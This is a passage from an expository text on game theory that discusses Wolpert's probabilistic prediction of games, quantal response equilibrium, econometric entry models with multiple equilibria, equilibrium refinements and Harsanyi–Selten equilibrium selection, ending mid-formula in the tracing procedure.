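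## Predicting games with probabilities over all joint strategies

A model of learning predicts where play will go only if the analyst knows the players' learning rule and starting point. Often the analyst knows neither and has only a description of the game. Wolpert, who first circulated *A Predictive Theory of Games* in 2005, argues that an analyst in this position should not begin by choosing an equilibrium concept. His argument has four steps:

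1. The analyst wants to predict the players' joint strategy, but knows only the players, actions and payoffs.
2. Many joint strategies are compatible with this information, so the analyst is uncertain which one the players will use.
3. Under axioms proposed by the physicist Richard Cox, anyone who expresses uncertainty in numbers and reasons consistently must use probability theory. The analyst therefore needs a probability distribution over joint strategies, and the description of the game gives no reason to assign probability 0 to almost all of them.
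4. An analyst who must give a single prediction also needs a loss function, which states how much each possible mistake would cost. The best prediction is the one with the lowest expected loss.

For example, suppose an innkeeper assigns probability 0.6 to both hunters choosing stag and 0.4 to both choosing hare. If both possible mistakes lead to the same loss, the innkeeper should predict stag. But if wrongly preparing for a stag leads to a loss of 3 and wrongly preparing for hares leads to a loss of 1, the expected loss is 1.2 from predicting stag and 0.6 from predicting hare. The innkeeper should then prepare for hares, even though a stag is more likely.

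Wolpert concludes that there is no need to find or refine the correct equilibrium concept, because the distribution and the loss function together normally give one prediction for every game. But this prediction is for the innkeeper, and isn't advice to either hunter on what to do. The innkeeper also needs a reason for choosing 0.6 over some other number, so the problem of selecting an equilibrium becomes one of choosing a distribution.

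### Averaging over equilibria

Wolpert claims that in many games a distribution cannot cover only the Nash equilibria, although that would be the simplest choice, and that in those games the analyst "should never predict a Nash outcome".

Applied to the stag hunt, his argument starts with an analyst who is certain that the hunters will play one of the two pure equilibria and gives each a probability of 1/2. On average, each hunter chooses stag half the time. The only best reply to such an opponent is hare, which yields 2.5 on average, compared with 2 for stag. The averaged prediction is therefore not an equilibrium, even though the analyst is certain that the hunters will play one.

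The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that the distribution is impossible. The analyst's distribution gives positive probability only to Nash equilibria, even though its average is not one. Similarly, someone who knows that a coin has either two heads or two tails may give heads a probability of 1/2 without believing that the coin is fair. The average is the best prediction if the loss is the square of the error, but if all errors are equally bad, the best prediction is one of the two equilibria.

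Averaging each hunter's behaviour separately also loses information. The analyst is certain that the hunters will make the same choice, whereas two independent hunters who each chose stag half the time would make different choices in half of all cases. Wolpert recognises that the players' actions are correlated in the analyst's prediction even if the players choose independently. In this example, the joint prediction is a correlated equilibrium.

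Preto, Fermé and Finger (2022), in *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria*, study an observer who knows that play will reach an equilibrium but not which one. Wolpert's claim would rule out such an observer. They call the observer's probabilities coherent if some distribution over the equilibria could produce them. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob have three actions each, and Bob plays his third action in every equilibrium in which Alice plays her second. An observer who gives Alice's second action a probability of 1/3 must therefore give Bob's third at least 1/3.

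In the stag hunt, an observer who expects a pure equilibrium must give both hunters the same probability of choosing stag. An observer who said 0.6 for the row player and 0.5 for the column player would pay 0.6 for a ticket worth 1 if the row player chose stag, and sell for 0.5 a ticket worth 1 if the column player did. The two tickets would have the same value in either pure equilibrium, so the observer would lose 0.1.

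Coherence is a weak requirement, and Preto and colleagues point out that coherent probabilities may still be far from reality. Coherence can also be hard to check, since deciding whether an observer's probabilities are coherent is NP-complete for some classes of games with a compact description. But a distribution over equilibria is clearly possible.

### Players who are uncertain themselves

Wolpert has a better argument about players who have never met. Each expects the others to play an equilibrium, but doesn't know which one. In his example, a player has three actions, with payoffs of 10, 0 and 9 if the others play the first equilibrium, and 0, 10 and 9 if they play the second. A player who thinks the two equilibria equally likely expects payoffs of 5, 5 and 9, and so chooses the third action, which belongs to neither equilibrium.

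This is a good reason to doubt that strangers will play an equilibrium. But if the others face similar payoffs, they will hedge too, and the player's belief about them will be wrong. A player who could reproduce their reasoning would notice this and reconsider. The example therefore depends on players who stop reasoning after one step, and it doesn't conflict with Aumann and Brandenburger's theorem, which requires each player to know what the others believe. In the stag hunt, hedging leads to an equilibrium, because two hunters who each think the pure equilibria equally likely will both choose hare.

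Whether players should reason in this way was already disputed in 1982. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) argued that a player should form beliefs about the opponent from all the available evidence and then maximise expected payoff. They thought that the search for solution concepts had blurred the distinction between advising players and predicting them, and that whether people play a game once or repeatedly matters more than whether it is zero-sum or how many players it has. *Prediction, bayesian deliberation and correlated equilibrium* (1998) credits them with pointing out that rational players who follow this advice need not reach a Nash equilibrium.

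Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that this approach amounted to "throwing away an important piece of information", namely that the players are rational and expect one another to be. He added that solution concepts can help a player form sensible expectations even about opponents who are not completely rational.

The information can matter. In the variant in which the row player gets 5 for catching hares while the column player hunts the stag, hare is always better for the row player. A column player who knows that the row player is rational should therefore choose hare, even after seeing other people choose stag 80 per cent of the time. That record alone would make stag appear to be worth 3.2 and hare 2.8.

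Kadane and Larkey can accept this, since a player is free to use the opponent's rationality as evidence. This evidence doesn't help in the original stag hunt, because common knowledge of rationality excludes neither action. Harsanyi therefore needed a further theory of which equilibrium rational players would expect.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Another way to spread probability more widely is to assume that players make mistakes. In *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1995) supposed that players choose better actions more often, but not always, and that they expect the same of one another. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the idea to psychologists who asked people to compare the intensity of two lights or two sounds. People's answers depended on the difference in intensity, but were partly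 random when the difference was small.

In a game, the difference in expected payoffs takes the place of the difference in intensity. Each player adds a random error to the expected payoff of each action and chooses the action with the higher total. With one standard distribution of errors, the result is the logit rule that Sandomirskiy and colleagues derived from axioms, and its parameter λ is larger when the errors are smaller. If p is the probability that each hunter chooses stag, then

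p = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(3p − 2))).

Here 3p − 2 is the expected payoff of stag minus that of hare. The probability p appears on both sides because each hunter's belief about the other must be correct. If λ is 0, the hunters choose at random. As λ grows, they come closer to always choosing a best reply. Doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ means little without the units of payoff.

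The equation has no simple solution, but one can find p by repeated substitution. With λ = 1, putting p = 0.5 into the right-hand side gives 0.378. Putting each result back in gives 0.296, then 0.247, and the values settle at about 0.196. At that value, both hunters choose stag 3.8 per cent of the time, both choose hare 64.7 per cent, and they choose differently 31.5 per cent.

With λ = 5, there are three solutions, at about 0.00005, 0.735 and 0.993, which are close to the hare, mixed and stag equilibria respectively. The second and third exist only if λ is above about 3.1, so hunters who make many mistakes cannot sustain the stag hunt. When they make few mistakes, the original selection problem returns. Repeated substitution leads to the lowest solution when it starts from 0.5 and to the highest when it starts from 0.8. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that the logit version selects a single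 Nash equilibrium in almost every game as the errors vanish, but at λ = 5 all three solutions meet the definition.

How much quantal response equilibrium excludes depends on what is assumed about the errors. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that without further assumptions the theory can accommodate any behaviour in any game. Goeree and colleagues explain how. If one action is worth 1 and another is worth 2, and only the first has an error, that error could be +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The error averages zero, but the player chooses the worse action 90 per cent of the time.

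Goeree and colleagues reply that applied work almost always assumes independent errors with the same distribution for every action. A player then chooses the better of two actions at least half the time. In the stag hunt, stag is better only if the other hunter chooses it with a probability above 2/3. So under this assumption no quantal response equilibrium, logit or otherwise, can have both hunters choosing stag with the same probability between 1/2 and 2/3. The assumption restricts predictions, but only loosely until the analyst also fixes the form of the errors and the value of λ.

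Quantal response equilibrium gives every outcome a positive probability, but it is still an equilibrium concept. For any given λ, the logit version allows at most three joint strategies in the stag hunt and excludes the rest. It also requires each hunter to know how often the other makes mistakes, which is hard to justify if they have never met.

### Wolpert's distribution

Wolpert derives the same formula from information theory. In *Information Theory*, he considers an analyst who knows the other players' strategies and one player's average payoff, but not that player's strategy. The logit strategy is the estimate that adds the least information beyond what the analyst knows. But in *A Predictive Theory of Games*, he objects that quantal response equilibrium makes a separate estimate of this kind for each player and then requires the estimates to agree. He wants a single inference about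 the whole joint strategy.

For this he needs a prior, which is a distribution that the analyst adopts before considering how well the players choose. His prior uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

S(q) = −Σ q(x) ln q(x),

where the sum is over all combinations of actions x. In the stag hunt, entropy is 0 for a pure joint strategy and reaches its maximum, ln 4, when both hunters choose at random. The prior gives each joint strategy a weight proportional to e^(αS(q)), where α ≥ 0 determines how strongly it favours spread-out strategies. Wolpert defends it as a cautious choice that adds as little information as possible, and points to its success in statistical physics.

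The prior does not depend on payoffs, and it gives each of the four pairs of actions in the stag hunt a probability of 1/4. Payoffs enter through an assumption about how well the players choose. Wolpert assumes that each player's skill stays the same from one occasion to the next, and that each player earns as much as a logit player with a certain λ would against the same opponents.

If a player has three or more actions, many strategies may earn the required amount, and the analyst's distribution covers them all. With two actions, the payoff determines the strategy unless the player is indifferent. In the stag hunt, then, if the analyst knows λ and it is finite, the only joint strategies left are the logit quantal response equilibria. There is one at λ = 1 and three at λ = 5, so Wolpert's method excludes as much as the equilibrium concept he criticises. The distribution covers a whole region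 only if the analyst is also uncertain about λ.

Wolpert simplifies his analysis by considering only joint strategies in which every player does at least as well as by choosing at random. This excludes the joint strategy in which one hunter always chooses stag and the other always chooses hare, because the hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0 and would get 1 on average by choosing at random. Wolpert says the analysis could be extended to include such cases.

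The prior also selects among equilibria in a questionable way. For perfectly rational players, Wolpert weights each Nash equilibrium by e^(αS). With α = 1, the mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt has a weight of 3.57 and each of the two pure equilibria has a weight of 1, so their probabilities are 64, 18 and 18 per cent. Wolpert's reason is that learning usually finds a spread-out equilibrium more easily than a pure one. But under the replicator dynamics, hunters move away from the mixed equilibrium and towards one of the pure ones, so an analyst who knew this would give the pure equilibria more weight than the mixed one.

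Wolpert allows for other priors and other assumptions about the players, and says the entropic prior is only one example. This makes his general approach easier to accept, but it also means the approach doesn't determine a prediction on its own.

### Equilibrium as a hypothesis

A defender of equilibrium can reply that it is meant as a hypothesis about the players, not as a description of the analyst's uncertainty. Wolpert largely agrees. He compares the axioms behind equilibrium concepts to proposed physical laws, which experiments can confirm or refute, whereas the rules of probability govern how the analyst should reason.

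If so, the fact that equilibria form a set of measure zero is not an objection. Under Kepler's first law, planets move in ellipses, which are a vanishingly small part of all possible curves, and this doesn't violate probability theory. An analyst can also be unsure whether a law is true, and might give a probability of 0.7 to the hypothesis that the hunters play an equilibrium and divide the remaining 0.3 among other joint strategies.

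Wolpert's objection still holds against anyone who gives the hypothesis a probability of 1 on the basis of the payoffs alone. But his alternative also needs hypotheses about the players. His assumption that their skill stays constant could be false, and he acknowledges that learning rules such as fictitious play may violate it. So in practice the analyst has to decide which hypotheses to adopt and how far the data can test them.

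### Estimating games with several equilibria

Econometricians face this decision when they use data on firms' behaviour to estimate the firms' profits. Suppose two firms each decide whether to enter a market. A firm that stays out earns nothing, and one that enters earns more if the other stays out. The econometrician sees which firms entered each of many markets, but only some of the factors that affect their profits.

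In some markets, either firm could make a profit alone, but both would lose money if both entered. These contested markets have two pure equilibria, one in which only the first firm enters and one in which only the second does. Suppose that, for certain values of the profit parameters, 10 per cent of markets are contested. The rest have only one equilibrium: neither firm enters in 15 per cent of all markets, only the first enters in 30 per cent, only the second in 20 per cent, and both in 25 per cent. The theory then predicts only that the first firm will enter alone in 30 to 40 per cent of markets.

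Around 1990, Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss avoided the problem by predicting only how many firms enter. In this example, exactly one firm enters in 60 per cent of markets, whichever equilibrium the firms play in the contested markets. But this approach discards information about which firm entered.

A second approach is to estimate a selection rule along with the profits. If the first firm enters alone in 36 per cent of markets, and the profit parameters above are correct, it must win 60 per cent of the contested markets. Like Wolpert's weights, the rule assigns a probability to each equilibrium, but it is estimated from data instead of derived from entropy. Patrick Bajari, Han Hong and Stephen Ryan used this approach in *Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information* (2010) to study which contractors bid for highway work in California. They found that firms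 were more likely to play an equilibrium if it maximised their joint profits.

A mistaken selection rule may distort the estimates of profit. If the econometrician assumes that the first firm wins every contested market when it actually wins half of them, the model predicts too often that this firm enters alone. To fit the data, the estimates may then understate the firm's profitability.

Elie Tamer showed in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (2003) that a selection rule is not necessary. The econometrician keeps every set of profit parameters for which the observed frequencies lie within the predicted ranges. The parameters above, for example, would be kept if the frequency for the first firm were 36 per cent but rejected if it were 45 per cent. Sometimes the data narrow the parameters to a single value. This can happen when, in some markets, the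 second firm is almost certain to stay out for reasons that don't affect the first. The first firm's decision then has no strategic element, so the econometrician can infer its profits from its choices.

Federico Ciliberto and Tamer applied the method to US airlines in *Market Structure and Multiple Equilibria in Airline Markets* (2009). They let each airline affect its competitors' profits differently, and found that large carriers such as American and Delta had different effects from low-cost ones. They also predicted, without assuming which equilibrium the airlines would play, that repealing the Wright Amendment, which restricted flights from Love Field in Dallas, would increase the number of markets served from that airport.

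This approach does not give the single distribution that Wolpert asks for. In *Imprecise Probabilities in Non-cooperative Games*, Nau (2011) lists multiple equilibria as one of several reasons why beliefs about a game's outcome may be imprecise. A range of 30 to 40 per cent expresses that imprecision, whereas a single figure would require a further assumption about the contested markets.

Tamer's bounds still assume that firms play an equilibrium. In *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games* (2008), Andrés Aradillas-López and Tamer examined what happens if one assumes only that they choose rationalizable actions. In a contested market, a firm may enter because it expects the other to stay out, or stay out because it expects the other to enter. Either firm may be wrong, so all four outcomes are possible. For the example above, the two assumptions lead to these predictions:

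| Firms that enter | Pure equilibrium | Rationalizable play |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 15% | 15–25% |
| Only the first | 30–40% | 30–40% |
| Only the second | 20–30% | 20–30% |
| Both | 25% | 25–35% |

Excluding non-equilibrium play therefore affects which profit parameters fit the data. If both firms entered in 30 per cent of markets, an econometrician who assumed pure equilibrium would reject these parameters, while one who assumed only rationalizable play could keep them. This would not by itself refute equilibrium, because other parameters might fit the data. The econometrician would also have to show that no parameters fit under equilibrium, or have separate evidence of the firms' profits.

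## Ruling out equilibria that rest on empty threats or odd beliefs

In the econometricians' example, both firms decide at the same time whether to enter a market. Suppose instead that one firm, the incumbent, is already there and sees whether a second firm enters. If the second firm enters, the incumbent either fights with a price war or acquiesces. Van Damme discusses a game of this kind with these payoffs, with the entrant's listed first.

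| | Fight | Acquiesce |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **Enter** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

The players are in equilibrium if the entrant enters and the incumbent acquiesces, and also if the entrant stays out and the incumbent plans to fight. In the second case, the entrant would get 0 instead of 1 by entering, and the incumbent loses nothing by planning to fight because it never has to fight. But if the entrant did enter, the incumbent would get 0 by fighting and 1 by acquiescing. The threat is therefore empty, and an entrant who knows the incumbent's payoffs should ignore it.

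Nash's argument about a known theory of rational play shows only that players have no reason to depart from an equilibrium if they expect the others to keep to it, and that expectation may be unreasonable. Hillas and Kohlberg explain that an irrational belief about each player can make the other look rational. For example, the entrant stays out because it believes the incumbent would fight, and the incumbent's plan to fight does it no harm because it believes the entrant will stay out. Many game theorists therefore came to regard equilibrium as necessary but not sufficient for a self-enforcing recommendation, and looked for further conditions.

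### Subgame perfection

Selten proposed the first such condition in 1965. A subgame is a part of a game that players could treat as a separate game, because everyone knows when they have reached it. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those they never reach. Backward induction finds such an equilibrium by solving the last decisions first and working back to the beginning. Here the incumbent would acquiesce, so the entrant gets 3 by entering and therefore enters. Every finite game has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium.

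Selten showed in 1978 that the result can be hard to believe. Suppose the incumbent owns a chain of stores and faces a new entrant in each of twenty towns, one after another. In the last town it has nobody left to deter, so it acquiesces. Fighting in the nineteenth town therefore cannot deter the last entrant, so it acquiesces there too, and so on back to the first town. Most people would expect the chain to fight early on to frighten off later entrants. Selten concluded that a theory of perfect rationality may be a poor guide to human behaviour. Others, including Kreps and Wilson, changed the game. If entrants think there is even a tiny chance that the incumbent prefers fighting, an ordinary incumbent with many towns ahead of it will fight so that they keep thinking so, and entrants will stay out.

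### Mistakes and beliefs

Subgame perfection cannot rule out an empty threat if no subgame begins where the threat would be carried out. Suppose the entrant can open either a large shop or a small one, and the incumbent must respond without knowing which. Fighting is the worse response to both. The incumbent's decision does not start a subgame, because the incumbent cannot tell which of two positions it is in. The only subgame is the whole game, so subgame perfection does not exclude an equilibrium that rests on the incumbent's threat to fight.

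In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975), Selten called his earlier use of the word "perfect" premature and gave the old concept its present name, subgame perfect. Under his new concept, trembling-hand perfection, players make every possible mistake with some small probability. A joint strategy s is perfect if it is the limit of a sequence of joint strategies that give every action positive probability, and each player's part in s is a best reply to every joint strategy in the sequence. If an entrant who means to stay out opens a shop by mistake one time in a thousand, the incumbent sometimes has to carry out its plan, so acquiescing is the better plan, whether or not a subgame begins there.

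However, this definition requires only that some pattern of mistakes support the equilibrium, even an odd one. Suppose opening a small shop is a mistake that loses the entrant 1 whatever happens, but gives the incumbent a reason to fight.

| | Fight | Acquiesce |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay out** | 1, 3 | 1, 3 |
| **Large shop** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| **Small shop** | −1, 3 | −1, 0 |

Let a and b be the probabilities that the entrant opens a large or a small shop by mistake. These mistakes add 3b to the incumbent's expected payoff if it plans to fight and a if it plans to acquiesce, so fighting is better when b > a/3. If the two mistakes are equally likely, there is a perfect equilibrium in which the entrant stays out for fear of a fight. Without the small shop, the threat to fight would not be credible and this equilibrium would not be perfect, even though no sensible entrant would open a small shop.

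Roger Myerson's proper equilibrium (1978) removes this defect by assuming that players make worse mistakes far less often. If one action gives a player a lower payoff than another, the player uses it at most ε times as often. A proper equilibrium is a limit of such joint strategies as ε shrinks to zero. When the incumbent plans to fight, the entrant loses 1 by opening a large shop and 2 by opening a small one. The probability of a small shop, b, is therefore at most ε times the probability of a large one, a, and the incumbent should acquiesce.

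In 1982, Kreps and Wilson made the players' beliefs part of the solution. A sequential equilibrium consists of strategies together with each player's beliefs, at every decision, about what has happened so far. Each player's strategy must be the best one from that point on, given those beliefs. The beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule where possible. Bayes' rule does not apply after a move that the strategies give zero probability, so Kreps and Wilson required the beliefs to be the limit of those that follow from strategies giving every action positive probability, as those strategies approach the equilibrium.

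For almost all payoffs, a sequential equilibrium is also perfect, and van Damme considers the explicit beliefs the main innovation. Making the beliefs explicit makes it easy to see which step in the reasoning behind an equilibrium is doubtful. In the example with two shops, the incumbent may fight if it believes an unexpected shop is small with probability above 1/4, and the definition allows that belief. Sequential equilibrium is therefore weaker than proper equilibrium, although it came later.

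### Strategic stability

Several of these concepts also depend on how the analyst describes the order of moves. Suppose the entrant first decides whether to enter and then, unseen by the incumbent, which shop to open. The plans and payoffs are the same as before, but a subgame now begins after entry, where a large shop is better for the entrant than a small one whatever the incumbent does. The incumbent should therefore acquiesce, and subgame perfection alone removes the threat. Hillas and Kohlberg compare two descriptions of this kind and argue that they are strategically identical, because a player can settle in advance everything they would consider during play. Selten disagreed, holding that a payoff table loses information about the game.

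In *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, Kohlberg and Mertens (1986) listed three conditions that a self-enforcing solution seems to need. It should respect backward induction, survive the repeated removal of dominated strategies, and be invariant, meaning that it is the same for games that differ only in their description.

A single joint strategy cannot always meet these conditions. Hillas and Kohlberg show that the order in which the analyst deletes player 1's dominated strategies can determine whether an otherwise indifferent player 2 should choose left or right. Kohlberg and Mertens therefore made the solution a set of equilibria. A stable set is a smallest closed set of equilibria such that, whatever mistakes players make, the game with those mistakes has an equilibrium close to the set if the mistakes are rare enough. Perfection requires an equilibrium to withstand only one pattern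 of mistakes.

The empty threat fails this test, because the incumbent acquiesces if the entrant opens large shops by mistake more than three times as often as small ones. But the definition fails two of its inventors' own requirements. In a three-player game by Faruk Gul, one stable set contains equilibria from separate groups and no subgame perfect equilibrium. Mertens later repaired the definition using topology. *On the Definition of the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (Hillas, 1990) repaired it by perturbing the players' best replies directly. Mertens's version, unlike Hillas's, ensures that players whose choices affect nobody else's payoffs cannot change the solution for the others.

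### Forward induction

Forward induction means inferring players' plans from their earlier moves, whereas backward induction means working out what rational players will do later. The standard example adds an option to the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but player 1 prefers a concert and player 2 a film. Player 1 can first decline to play and take a certain payoff of 2, leaving player 2 with nothing. If player 1 enters, both choose between the concert and the film at the same time.

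| | Concert | Film |
|---|---|---|
| **Decline** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Enter, then concert** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Enter, then film** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Suppose player 1 declines to enter because both players expect that they would go to the film if player 1 entered. This equilibrium is subgame perfect and even proper. If player 2 plans to choose the film, player 1 gets a higher payoff from entering and choosing the film than from entering and choosing the concert. Entering for the film is therefore the less harmful mistake, and player 2's best response to it is to choose the film.

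Yet player 1 gave up a payoff of 2 to enter, and can get at most 1 by entering for the film. If player 1 is rational and entered on purpose, they must be hoping for 3. Player 2 should therefore choose the concert, and player 1, foreseeing this, should enter. Deleting dominated strategies leads to the same result. Declining is always better for player 1 than entering for the film, and once the strategy of entering for the film is deleted, player 2 never does better with the film than with the concert.

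Van Damme shows that invariance and backward induction together also lead to the same outcome. Player 1 could use a lottery to decline with probability 3/4 and otherwise enter and choose the concert. The lottery pays player 1 2.25 if player 2 chooses the concert and 1.5 if player 2 chooses the film, whereas entering and choosing the film pays 0 and 1 in those cases. By invariance, adding the lottery to the subgame as a third option should not change the solution. The film is then dominated for player 1 within the subgame, so player 2 can rule out that choice without considering why player 1 entered.

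The opposite view is that only the remaining subgame matters. Once player 1 has entered, they can no longer take the sure 2, and the players face an ordinary, symmetric battle of the sexes. A theory that treats them alike must select its mixed equilibrium, in which each chooses their own favourite with probability 3/4. Player 1 then expects 3/4 from either the concert (3 × 1/4) or the film (1 × 3/4). Since this is less than 2, player 1 should decline to enter, and player 2 should interpret entry as a mistake.

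Each view is coherent because the players' expectations support one another. If player 2 reads entry as a signal, player 1 has a reason to enter. If player 2 reads it as a slip, player 1 has no reason to enter on purpose, so entry could only be a slip.

The views cannot be combined. If player 2, rather than player 1, could decline to play, forward induction would favour the film, with payoffs of 1 and 3. The solution of the same subgame would then depend on which player could have declined. This contradicts the requirement, which Harsanyi and Selten adopted, that a game's context should not affect its solution. Forward induction seems the more natural way to interpret the choice of a person who has just given up a sure 2. It is less natural if one person decides whether to enter and another then plays the game, because the first person's decision need not reveal the second's plan.

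Under forward induction, even an option that nobody uses can also affect the outcome. Suppose player 1 cannot decline to play, but can publicly destroy 1 unit of their own payoff before an ordinary battle of the sexes.

1. Destroying the unit and then choosing the film pays player 1 at most 0, and player 1 can guarantee an average of 3/4 without destroying anything. So if player 1 destroys the unit, player 2 should expect the concert.
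2. Player 1 can therefore secure 3 − 1 = 2 by destroying the unit.
3. A player 1 who leaves the unit alone must hope for more than 2, so player 2 should expect the concert in that case too.

Player 1 gets 3 and destroys nothing. The steps are valid, but they require player 2 to treat doing nothing as a message, which few people seem likely to do.

### Moves that should not happen

Backward induction has a similar weakness. In a game that van Damme adapts from Philip Reny, player 1 may take $1 or leave it. If player 1 leaves it, player 2 may take $2 or leave it. If player 2 leaves it, player 1 may take $4 or leave it, in which case each player gets $3. Working back from the end, player 1 would take the $4, so player 2 should take the $2, and player 1 should therefore take the first dollar.

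But suppose player 1 leaves the dollar. Player 2 has now seen a move that the analysis excluded. If this leads player 2 to put a probability above 2/3 on player 1 leaving the 4 as well, player 2 does better by leaving the 2. Player 1 might then gain by leaving the dollar. The case for taking the dollar therefore depends on player 2 still believing that player 1 is rational after seeing evidence to the contrary.

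Reny and others object that players cannot still have common knowledge of rationality after such a move. Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction in games where players see every earlier move. But the theorem is little help to player 2, who must decide what to believe when that knowledge seems to have broken down. Hillas and Kohlberg reply that what follows an irrational move is irrelevant, because rational players won't make that move. They admit that this argument is less convincing when the move is irrational only because of what would follow, as it is here.

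Which equilibria are ruled out depends heavily on what a player infers from an unexpected move. In 1988, Drew Fudenberg, Kreps and David Levine showed that if such a move may indicate that the players' payoffs are not as described, every Nash equilibrium can be self-enforcing. For example, the incumbent's threat is credible if unexpected entry happens only in markets where the incumbent does better by fighting. Refinements therefore need an explanation of why unexpected moves happen, which the payoffs do not provide.

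There are so many refinements partly because each deals with unexpected moves in its own way. Some are incompatible. Mertens described a game in which two people with nearly identical interests vote on which of them should make a decision. In the only equilibrium without dominated strategies, each votes for themselves. But if both may make mistakes when deciding, at least one is no more reliable than the other, and so does better by voting for the other. No equilibrium of this game is therefore both undominated and perfect at every move.

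None of these concepts rules out either the stag pair or the hare pair. Both are strict equilibria, so rare mistakes don't change either hunter's best choice, and neither includes a threat or a move that needs explaining. Forward induction could favour stag if one hunter had first turned down a certain payoff of 3.5, because hare gives at most 3, but the ordinary stag hunt has no earlier move to interpret. Hillas and Kohlberg treat the choice between such equilibria as a separate problem. They regard an equilibrium that gives both players 1 as fully self-enforcing even if another would give them 10.

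## Harsanyi and Selten's procedure for picking one equilibrium

Refinements leave the choice between stag and hare open, but Nash's argument about a known theory of rational play needs a theory that makes such choices in every game. Harsanyi and Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), tried to supply one. Van Damme derives their theory from three postulates:

1. The theory recommends exactly one joint strategy in each game.
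2. The recommendation is self-enforcing, so it must be an equilibrium.
3. The recommendation depends only on the mathematical structure of the game, whatever the context in which people play it.

The third postulate rules out appeals to custom or to the players' behavior before the game. The theory must give the same advice to two hunters who have always hunted the stag together and two who have always hunted hares if their payoffs are the same. The postulates also imply that a symmetric game has a symmetric solution. In the battle of the sexes this leaves only the mixed equilibrium, although either pure equilibrium would give both players more. This is a serious drawback, and a couple with a shared history would have good reason to play one of the pure equilibria instead.

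### The steps of the procedure

The procedure replaces a game with simpler ones until it can compare a few candidates directly:

1. Perturb the game. Assume that every player chooses each action by mistake with the same tiny probability ε, solve the resulting game, and let ε shrink to zero.
2. Decompose it. If the incentives of some group of players do not depend on what anyone else does, solve that group's game first and treat its solution as fixed for the others.
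3. Reduce it. Remove every inferior action, meaning one for which some alternative is a best reply to all the same beliefs and to others besides. Merge actions that are duplicates of one another.
4. List the candidates. Look for the smallest sets of actions that are closed under best replies, so that a player who expects the others to stay within the set has no reason to leave it. Each of these sets supplies one candidate.
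5. Compare the candidates, first by payoff dominance and then by risk dominance. If several survive, start from their average and apply the tracing procedure described below.

The analyst may have to go round more than once, because removing an action can make a further decomposition possible.

In the stag hunt, the first three steps change nothing important. A hunter who is sure the other will hunt the stag does best to hunt it too, so stag on its own is a closed set. Hare is closed for the same reason. The candidates are the stag pair and the hare pair. The mixed equilibrium is not a candidate, because it uses both actions and the set containing both has smaller closed sets inside it.

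Van Damme reports several applications of the theory. Two people who get nothing unless they agree on how to divide a dollar receive half each. If one of them can take a sure amount α instead, that person receives the larger of √α and 1/2, so an alternative worth 20 cents makes no difference, but one worth 36 cents raises the share to 60 cents. When firms decide whether to enter a market, those with the lowest entry costs enter until another entrant would lose money. Werner Güth and Selten applied the theory to the sale of an art object that only the seller knows to be genuine or fake. The price jumped at certain parameter values, and they admitted that they had no plausible intuitive explanation for the jumps.

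### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

One equilibrium payoff-dominates another if it gives every player more, as the stag pair does compared with the hare pair.

Risk dominance compares what the players would lose by deviating alone. In a two-player game with two actions each and two strict equilibria, the equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses risk-dominates the other. Each hunter loses 1 by leaving the stag pair and 2 by leaving the hare pair, so the products are 1 and 4, and the hare pair is risk-dominant.

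The same comparison can be made with areas in the square of joint strategies. Stag is the best reply for both hunters when each chooses it with probability above 2/3, a region that covers 1/9 of the square. Hare is the best reply for both when each probability is below 2/3, a region that covers 4/9, so the ratio is again 1 to 4.

Harsanyi and Selten also derived the product rule from axioms for games of this kind:

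1. Completeness: either one equilibrium risk-dominates the other or neither does.
2. Symmetry: if the game is symmetric and the players prefer different equilibria, neither equilibrium dominates.
3. Best-reply invariance: two games with the same best replies have the same ranking.
4. Monotonicity: if neither equilibrium dominates, or one already does, then making that one more attractive to a player makes it dominant.

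These settle the stag hunt through a comparison with another game, in which the hunters get nothing unless they choose the same action. Matching on stag pays the row player 2 and the column player 1, and matching on hare pays them 1 and 2. By symmetry, neither equilibrium dominates. If the row player's payoff from matching on hare rises from 1 to 4, the hare pair dominates by monotonicity. Each player should then choose stag only if the other does so with a probability above 2/3, as in the stag hunt. By best-reply invariance, the hare pair therefore dominates in the stag hunt too.

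Most of the controversy concerns best-reply invariance. Suppose someone gives each hunter an extra million whenever the other hunts the stag. The stag pair now gives each hunter 1,000,004, and the hare pair still gives each 2. But a hunter's own choice doesn't affect whether they receive the million, so the best replies don't change and the hare pair remains risk-dominant. This result is reasonable if each hunter considers only the effects of their own choice. Anyone who finds it absurd must think that the hunters have a reason to aim for a good joint result.

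### The tracing procedure

The product rule covers only small games. For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten define risk dominance by a process in which players gradually form their expectations. The players know that the solution is one of two equilibria, but not which one.

They begin with a prior, which in the stag hunt they find as follows:

1. A hunter imagines that the other already knows the solution, and gives probability z to its being the stag pair.
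2. The hunter's best reply is stag if z is above 2/3 and hare if it is below.
3. Nobody else knows z, so others treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely.
4. They therefore expect this hunter to choose stag with probability 1/3.

If both hunters acted on this prior, both would choose hare, which is not what the prior predicts. The linear tracing procedure, which Harsanyi proposed in 1975, removes the discrepancy by degrees. For every t from 0 to 1, it gives player i the payoff

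uᵢᵗ(s) = t uᵢ(s) + (1 − t) uᵢ(sᵢ, p₋ᵢ),

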